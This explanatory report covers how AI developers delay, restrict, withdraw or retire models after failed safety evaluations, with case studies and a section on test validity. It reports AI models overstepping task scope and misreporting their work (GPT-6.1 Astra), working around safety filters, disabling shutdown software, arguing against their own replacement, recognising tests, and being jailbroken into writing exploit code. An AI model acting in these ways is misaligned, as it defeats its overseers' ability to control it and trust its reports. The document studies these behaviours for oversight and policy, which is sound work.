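# Withdrawing AI models after failed safety evaluations: the decision, the incentives and public reporting

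## What it means to withdraw an AI model

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour. When a model does badly on these tests, the developer has to choose whether to repair it, limit its use or stop offering it. Strictly, withdrawing a model means ending outside access to it after its release. The word is also used more loosely for models that were never released to the public. For example, OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Some statutes have their own definitions of withdrawal and recall.

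Few decisions to withdraw an AI model make it disappear. What remains depends on how companies build models and how many versions of a model exist at the same time.

### From base model to product

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which surveys the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, developers collect and clean the data before pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed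 a broad range of information but is not yet ready to be a product.

Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They alternate this training with tests until the results meet their specification, and save copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, as they go. One base model can produce many checkpoints that differ in skill and caution. Some are never intended for release. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for testing. The checkpoint that a developer puts forward for public release is the release candidate.

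The developer then builds a system around the release candidate, with a chat window, access to the web, and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. By these terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software. The distinction matters when reading an announcement, because a developer can replace a filter without changing the weights, or replace the model behind a product without renaming the product.

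Developers begin safety evaluations before the end of this sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests at release) describes evaluating several snapshots of the model during training. The company bases its final determination on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Internal use also provides evidence. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that monitoring caught rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. A developer's employees may therefore already be using a release candidate for their work when it fails an evaluation.

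### Three kinds of evaluation, and what "fail" means in each

A failed evaluation is a result on the wrong side of a limit that the developer or a regulator set beforehand. These limits differ in kind depending on whether the test measures a dangerous ability, the model's behaviour or its safeguards.

In tests of dangerous ability, unlike other safety tests, a model fails by doing well. Anthropic uses two thresholds when it tests whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities and released it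 with protections that include real-time filters, access controls and security against theft of the weights. Crossing such a threshold therefore adds requirements for release but does not necessarily prevent it. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and says it errs on the side of assuming so.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit scores models on behaviours such as misleading users and cooperating with misuse. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, so whether it passed depends on which predecessor it is compared with. Every model misbehaves at some rate, so somebody has to set a threshold on a continuous scale. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on behaviour too, in staying within the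 limits of its task and in telling users accurately what it had done.

The third example is jailbreak testing, which measures the strength of safeguards. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its refusals and filters should prevent, and the testers attack the product much as a hostile user would. The result applies to the whole system, on a given date, against a given group of attackers. A single serious jailbreak is enough for a failure, but the developer can often respond by changing a filter without changing the weights. A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem, because this kind of testing can establish little more than that the testers found no serious jailbreak. Anthropic, for example, reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1.

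Which version of a model to test depends on the question. Testers want one with as few safeguards as possible to learn what the weights can do, and the finished product to learn what a customer can extract. Anthropic therefore states which configuration it tested for each result.

Even a limit fixed in advance leaves room for judgment. When Anthropic tested whether a model could run an influence campaign, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated models. These reasons are reasonable, but the developer was using them to set aside a result that would otherwise have counted against its own model.

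### The range of actions

A developer whose model fails a safety evaluation can do anything from delaying its release to deleting it. The actions below run from the mildest to the most final.

| Action | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Outside use, until a later date | Internal use and further training |
| Restriction | Some users or some functions | The same weights, for everyone and everything else |
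| Return to an earlier version | Outside use of the faulty version | The earlier version, often from the same base model; internal use of the newer one |
| Withholding | Outside release of that model | Internal use; reuse of the base model; training of other models on its outputs |
| Withdrawal | Outside access through the developer's own service | All that withholding leaves, plus service on partners' platforms and any copies that customers hold |
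| Discontinuation | Further versions in the model family | Existing versions, unless the developer also withdraws them; the base model under another name |
| Deletion of the weights | All use of the developer's own copy | Copies elsewhere; other models from the same base; models trained on the outputs |

A company can delay a model at any stage, and the effect depends heavily on which stage it delays. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. Delaying pre-training means the base model is created later, whereas delaying only the launch leaves a finished model on the company's computers.

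A developer can restrict a model without changing its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two products with identical weights, but Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations. Mythos 5.1 also powers a code-scanning product that is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Because the dangerous ability stays in the weights, the restriction is only as good as the filters and the vetting.

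A developer can return to an earlier version only if that version is in service. Developers continually retire old models to free computing capacity, and requests to a model fail once Anthropic has retired it. A developer that has already retired the earlier version must therefore restore it first. The earlier version may also have the same fault, particularly if both versions come from the same base model.

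A developer that withholds a model can still use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor, so withholding is the action that outsiders most easily mistake for ending all use of a model. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with the Anthropic spokesperson's statement that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills also points out that unreleased models were behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Outsiders are poorly placed to check on internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that public knowledge of how companies build and safeguard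 advanced models is limited, especially for models they use only internally.

An unreleased model can still influence released ones through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though nothing in that suggests that a failed model was a source. Still, distillation could pass a withheld model's skills, and conceivably its faults, to a model the public uses, and none of the seven actions prevents this for outputs that the developer has already collected.

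The best-documented withdrawals are routine retirements, which are unrelated to safety but use the same mechanisms. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running list of retirement dates, a model moves from active to legacy (no more updates), then to deprecated (still working, with a retirement date and a recommended replacement), then to retired. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, which is sensible for a planned retirement but far too slow for a dangerous model. The dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they offer through their cloud services.

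A retired model can remain available. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but all paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and programmers can get access on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Many customers train a model further for their own purposes. When the developer withdraws the original model, it can also switch off the adapted versions that run on its own machines, but not those whose weights the customers hold.

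### Why published weights cannot come back

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A person who has the files for such an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on without contacting the developer. Removing the download page only stops new downloads from that page. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight advanced AI, says these models come with "no undo button".

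The fullest treatment is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI has released open models of its own, so it has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The developer also can no longer see who uses the model or for what. It can publish a corrected version if it finds a flaw, but people running adapted versions must choose to adopt the correction. Anyone with the skill can train the safeguards away and redistribute the result, and even further training on ordinary data can weaken them unintentionally, so the model in circulation a year later may be less safe than the one the developer tested.

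The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. *Beyond the Binary* notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as proof of safety. Tse and colleagues also give weight to the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny and safety research that requires direct access to the weights.

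Delaying and withholding release are the only actions that work fully on an open-weight model, and both have to happen before publication. Tse and colleagues therefore want more cautious limits in pre-release tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worst-case testing before release as a priority, including deliberately retraining the model to cause harm. It also recommends tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, because prevention alone will not be enough.

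### Keeping or deleting the weights

A developer that holds the only copies of a failed model could erase it permanently. However, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released or deployed for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs little, but keeping models available to users is expensive, and that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

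Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving retired models, some of which apply more than others to a model that failed a safety evaluation. Research is the most relevant, because investigators need the model to study why it misbehaved, and testers can try new evaluations on a model already known to be unsafe. Anthropic also wants to avoid permanently losing options. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and resorted to misaligned behaviour when the scenario offered no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

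As worded, the promise does not cover a release candidate that fails before release or significant internal use, so the developer is still free to delete it along with the evidence of what went wrong.

There is still a case for deleting a model's weights, because they can be stolen, or put back into use when priorities change. If the model failed because of how it behaved, keeping the weights under tight security seems clearly better, since studying the model is the way to avoid repeating the fault. If it failed because it has a dangerous ability, the choice is closer. It depends on how good the security is and whether the developer's newer models have the same ability, in which case deleting the old one gains little.

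### The name and the model underneath

When a developer announces that it has shelved or discontinued a model, it usually means the product with that name, and the base model underneath may still be used. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also reports that the company is refining the underlying model while it investigates what caused the regression. Both articles draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they amount to one source.

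Developers can reuse a base model in this way in good faith. Pre-training takes most of the chips and time, and much of the recent improvement in models has come from post-training, so a developer can get a considerably different model from the same base. Redoing post-training may well remove a fault that arose there, but the next product could inherit a fault that arose in the base model. When OpenAI cancelled the launch, it had not established at which stage the fault arose.

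Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the reverse case, two names for one set of weights. When a developer announces that it has stopped a model, readers therefore need to know which checkpoint it has stopped, what else shares the base model, and who is still using either. Any such announcement raises three questions: when a developer should stop and at which of these levels, what distorts that choice, and what the developer should disclose about it.

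## Models withheld, recalled or retired, and what the public was told

Few cases of developers stopping AI models on safety grounds are on public record, and the best-documented ones date from 2025 and 2026. The important facts in each case are what failed, who found the failure, what the developer stopped, what stayed in use, and who told the public.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. It had designed the model to handle more complex tasks without human help. On Monday 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the launch would not go ahead. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says OpenAI confirmed the report later that day.

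Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's own testers found GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. The first measured what OpenAI calls scope authorization, meaning whether a model stays within what the user has allowed it to do. Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and in some cases it used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. The second measured how honestly the model reports on its own work, and Astra did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

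These two faults make each other worse. When an agent oversteps, the user can at least undo the damage if the agent reports it, but may not know there is anything to undo if the agent misreports its actions.

The model had improved in one respect, being less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, Digital Trends reports. The gain and the loss could well be connected, since training that rewards persistence may not teach a model to distinguish an obstacle from a limit, but this is only a guess.

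Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* gives no failure rate, number of test runs or threshold, so it is unclear how far the model fell short. Jain described the shortfall mildly, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The closest thing to a baseline for GPT-6.1 Astra is a test result for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 48%. Sol was running without its production safeguards, and OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether GPT-6 Astra was too. If OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra the same test, any overstepping would count as a regression from zero, so "worse than its predecessor" could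 describe a small problem or a large one.

Cancelling the launch did not necessarily end use of the model inside OpenAI, and Reuters does not report whether staff kept using it. Jain said the company wants development to be safe whether or not a model reaches users, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for the models it ships. This implies a lower bar for internal use. That is partly reasonable, because a company can monitor its own staff more closely than the public. But overstepping and misreporting are at least as serious in an agent that works on the company's own code and research systems.

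A separate pause may have limited internal use of GPT-6.1 Astra for a time. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI had recently paused training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. The article does not specify whether the pause covered Astra.

OpenAI kept the base model and planned to correct the faults with reinforcement learning, training that rewards desired behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI also kept the 6.1 name. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation,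 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

The documents for that launch are the closest thing to a follow-up on the cancelled model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's overview, in which OpenAI reports that the two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The released successor was therefore also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting on its own work, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The fault may well be much smaller in the newer model, but this comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much of the 6.1 fault OpenAI repaired and how much it decided to accept.

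Most of what the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra itself comes from one executive's remarks to journalists. She said what both faults were. However, a developer normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model that never launches can easily go without one.

### Anthropic's hold on general release

Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of all its new frontier models, without naming any that had failed a test. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay on 30 November, Scripps News reports. OpenAI's earlier decision had concerned a single release candidate, which it judged inadequate.

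According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, Anthropic will end the hold once it gets better at flagging misuse. If so, the weakness is in the monitoring around the models and not necessarily in the models themselves. As described there, the condition includes no measure of success, so outsiders would have to take Anthropic's word that it had been met.

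The hold applies only to new frontier models, so the updates to Mythos and Fable that Anthropic released in the preceding months stay in use. The word "general" also seems to allow limited release to vetted organisations, which is how the company has handled Mythos.

Anthropic announced one limit on internal use. For 14 days after training, a model that advances the frontier cannot be used for research on future models, although safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which suggests he sees 14 days as a modest start.

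In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes, and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can end the hold whenever it likes.

Readers could easily have missed the hold on releases. The essay runs to more than 4,000 words and is largely about legislation. The Associated Press story, which WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, led with a different measure, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Amodei said that no particular security incident had prompted the training delay. In the press accounts, he did not say the same about the decision to stop releasing models.

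### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a leading model went out of service worldwide on the US government's orders, three days after its release. Anthropic had released it on 9 June as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which, like their 5.1 successors, were one model with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

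Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

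The order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government cited national security, saying that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, whose cloud service also offers Claude models. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit one.

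Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that such a narrow jailbreak should not be cause to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

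Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a filter that blocked this help would protect very little, because the same help is freely available elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers rated the original safeguards much more highly than the order implied.

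According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials called Amodei about the jailbreak before the order, and afterwards complained that he had not taken it seriously enough because he explained why he saw no need to take the model down. The administration then made a fix the condition for Fable 5's return. thezvi thought no real fix was possible, because a model that finds a flaw in order to repair it has also found one that an attacker could use. In his view, Anthropic could either allow such requests or remove much of the model's ability to code.

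Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government first approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that the wrong users would get them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards for testing before release, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

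This was hardly a failed evaluation in the strict sense, because nobody had set a limit beforehand. Anthropic itself says that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. It has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and the current proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
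- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the others, since a simple request to fix some code was apparently enough. The scheme's result for Fable 5 would therefore depend on the relative weights of the four criteria, which Anthropic has not yet specified.

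The public learned more about this case than about GPT-6.1 Astra, probably because Anthropic and the government disagreed. Anthropic published its objections within hours and a detailed account at the end. The government's side came out in pieces, through an official who confirmed the directive, a post by Lutnick and press reports about Amazon.

### Earlier cases

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users, and OpenAI began to roll it back on 28 April, restoring an earlier version.

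OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its standard evaluations had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update on the basis of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision. It suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy.

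The model did not fail any evaluation, because none measured the fault. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when the metrics looked good. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with that promise, although by then the company also had evaluations that detected the problem.

In November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. Scientists showed that the model could produce authoritative-sounding text with false claims and invented references. Meta took the demonstration down after three days but left the model available to researchers.

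A team at Microsoft published the weights of its model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and removed them soon afterwards. The team said it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before release. People who had already downloaded the weights posted copies elsewhere.

In autumn 2025 Google removed Gemma, a family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. Google said it had never intended consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. Developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them.

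| Case | What failed | Who found it | What stopped | What stayed in use | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Accuracy | Outside scientists | Public demonstration | The model, for researchers | Critics, then Meta |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | A required test, which the team skipped | Microsoft's team | Official download | Copies of the weights | Microsoft's team |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Sycophancy | Some testers before launch; users after it | One update | An earlier version | Users, then OpenAI |
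| Gemma, 2025 | Accuracy about a real person | A US senator | Access through AI Studio | Developer access; downloaded weights | The senator, then Google |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Safeguards, in a disputed jailbreak | Amazon's researchers | All customer access, until a staged return | Anthropic's other models | Anthropic; later US officials and the press |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staying within scope; honest reporting | OpenAI's testers | Planned launch | Base model; internal use unclear | Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI |
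| Anthropic's hold, November 2026 | No named model; flagging of misuse needs work | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Released models; internal use, with a 14-day limit on some research | Anthropic's chief executive |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of these models that its developer stopped before release because of its own test results. Such tests may catch problems more often than this suggests, because a release candidate that fails, goes back for more training and then passes may never make the news.

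### When the reason is unclear

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is harder to classify. Google shelved the model in 2026 and moved on to the Gemini 4 series, of which it released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google might have found a safety fault, or it might equally have found the model too weak or too expensive to sell next to its successor. Outsiders would see only that the model was never released in either case, which alone is no reason to count Gemini 3.5 Pro as a safety case.

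Motives can also be mixed. Engadget notes that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only a week after telling the New York Times that its agents had targeted the websites of two US government agencies. Launching a model with a known tendency to overstep would have been embarrassing at that moment as well as unsafe. Jain's account of the two regressions makes safety the better-supported explanation, but it does not rule out a wish to avoid embarrassment.

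### Studies of abandoned and cancelled systems

Two studies have looked at larger numbers of cases, but they cover algorithmic systems in general, few of which resemble a frontier model. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 cases of what it calls algorithm abandonment, an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. Coding the cases for recurring themes revealed a common process with six phases: discovery of a harm, diagnosis of its cause, dissemination of the findings, dialogue with the system's owner, the decision, and the "death" of the system. The phases can repeat, so campaigners may return to gathering evidence after an owner refuses to act.

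In the Fable 5 case, most of this process happened within three weeks, and the system came back at the end. GPT-6.1 Astra hardly fits the pattern, because OpenAI found the harm and made the decision before outsiders knew of either. Johnson and colleagues' model is therefore more useful for systems already in use, where people outside the organisation can see the harm and press for change.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. The systems did work such as detecting welfare fraud, assessing risks to children and supporting the police. The reasons for stopping them included doubts about whether they worked, criticism from civil society, press investigations and legal action. A public body can drop a harmful system on the ground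 that it does not work, without having to concede that it caused harm.

Both studies cover only systems whose cancellation had become public, so they can show how organisations come to abandon a system but not how often a harmful one stays in use.

They do show that organisations sometimes end a whole system for good. No developer is publicly known to have ended an entire family of large AI models because its models repeatedly failed safety evaluations. The Astra line continued with GPT-6.2 and the Fable line with 5.2, while GPT-4o was rolled back to an earlier version. Galactica comes closest, but its demonstration closed after a single public failure. A developer could also have ended an unreleased family without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

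## Checking that a failure is real and that a later pass means something

Repeated failures are a reason to end a model family only if the fault lies in the models and not in the tests. If a developer keeps retesting, a model that is still unsafe may eventually pass by luck. The developer can guard against both errors by deciding the order of work before it sees any results.

### Looking for faults in the test

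Drug makers also have to check whether a failure is real when a batch fails a laboratory test. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US medicines regulator, divides the investigation into two stages. The laboratory first checks its own measurement, including the instrument, the calculations, the materials and whether the analyst followed the method. If it finds clear evidence of an error, it invalidates the result. If the evidence is unclear, nobody may attribute the result to laboratory error, and the manufacturer then investigates how it made the batch.

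AI developers should copy this rule, since a test of an AI agent has many parts that can break. Testers may have loaded the wrong checkpoint, a simulated tool may have crashed, or the grading program may have scored a refusal as compliance. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts of the failed runs, and should also read a sample of the passing ones, because checking only the failures can raise the model's score but not lower it.

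Evaluators can also check their set-up by reproducing a known result. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, it first ran a set of science questions for which DeepSeek had published a score. It got the same score, which ruled out errors in its own set-up.

If the test seems sound, the developer repeats it with a number of runs fixed in advance. Repeating the original cases shows whether the failure was due to chance. Running new cases written to the same design shows whether the fault extends beyond the original scenarios.

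### Varying the wording

A sound test can still give very different results depending on how the testers phrase the task. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, put the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when Fangcun gave the model only a warning of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

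With a 5% limit, the same weights would have failed under one wording and passed under the other. Both figures are correct. Few people add an instruction about shutdowns when they give an agent a job, so 39% is probably closer to the default rate. The 2% figure would apply to a product in which the developer adds that instruction to every session. A developer that tries both wordings and picks the more favourable one has in effect given itself two attempts to pass.

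Fangcun's result also has limits. The Straits Times doesn't give the number of runs. It reports that the tests took place between 4 and 25 October but that the model was released on 17 October, so the earliest runs may have been on a different version. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that he wanted to highlight problems common to large models.

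Researchers can also vary the wording of a test's instructions to find out why a model failed. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro to re-examine a shutdown test designed by Palisade Research. The model had to fetch a series of maths problems and answer them all at the end. Partway through, it was told that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately, and ran each version of the instructions 1,000 times.

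| What the instructions said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. Google DeepMind concludes that the failures came from a conflict between two instructions and are not good evidence of a drive to survive. The scoring rule also mattered, because a run in which the model saved its work before shutting down counted as a failure here, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

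One commenter objected that the clearer instructions hide the problem without removing it, because the model still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. The objection seems right for a decision about release. The cause of a failure matters a great deal for repairing it, but a user whose agent disables a control is no better off if the cause was ambiguous instructions. Google DeepMind itself regards the behaviour as a real accident risk.

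Whether a model obeys an instruction can depend on where the instruction appears as well as how it is worded. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than when it was in the user's message. A developer that fixes a fault by adding a line to the system prompt therefore has to repeat the test with the line there.

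### Whether the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This only requires the model to pick up on cues, such as an oddly neat scenario, and does not require consciousness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of real use. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. These scores probably overstate how well models recognize tests in practice, because a model that can tell the difference when asked may not consider the question during a task.

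The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and behaving differently in it as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased how often it misbehaved covertly, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. A developer therefore has to check each model and each behaviour separately.

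The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions being tested, but this misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to the weights can examine the model's internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use in all six models examined.

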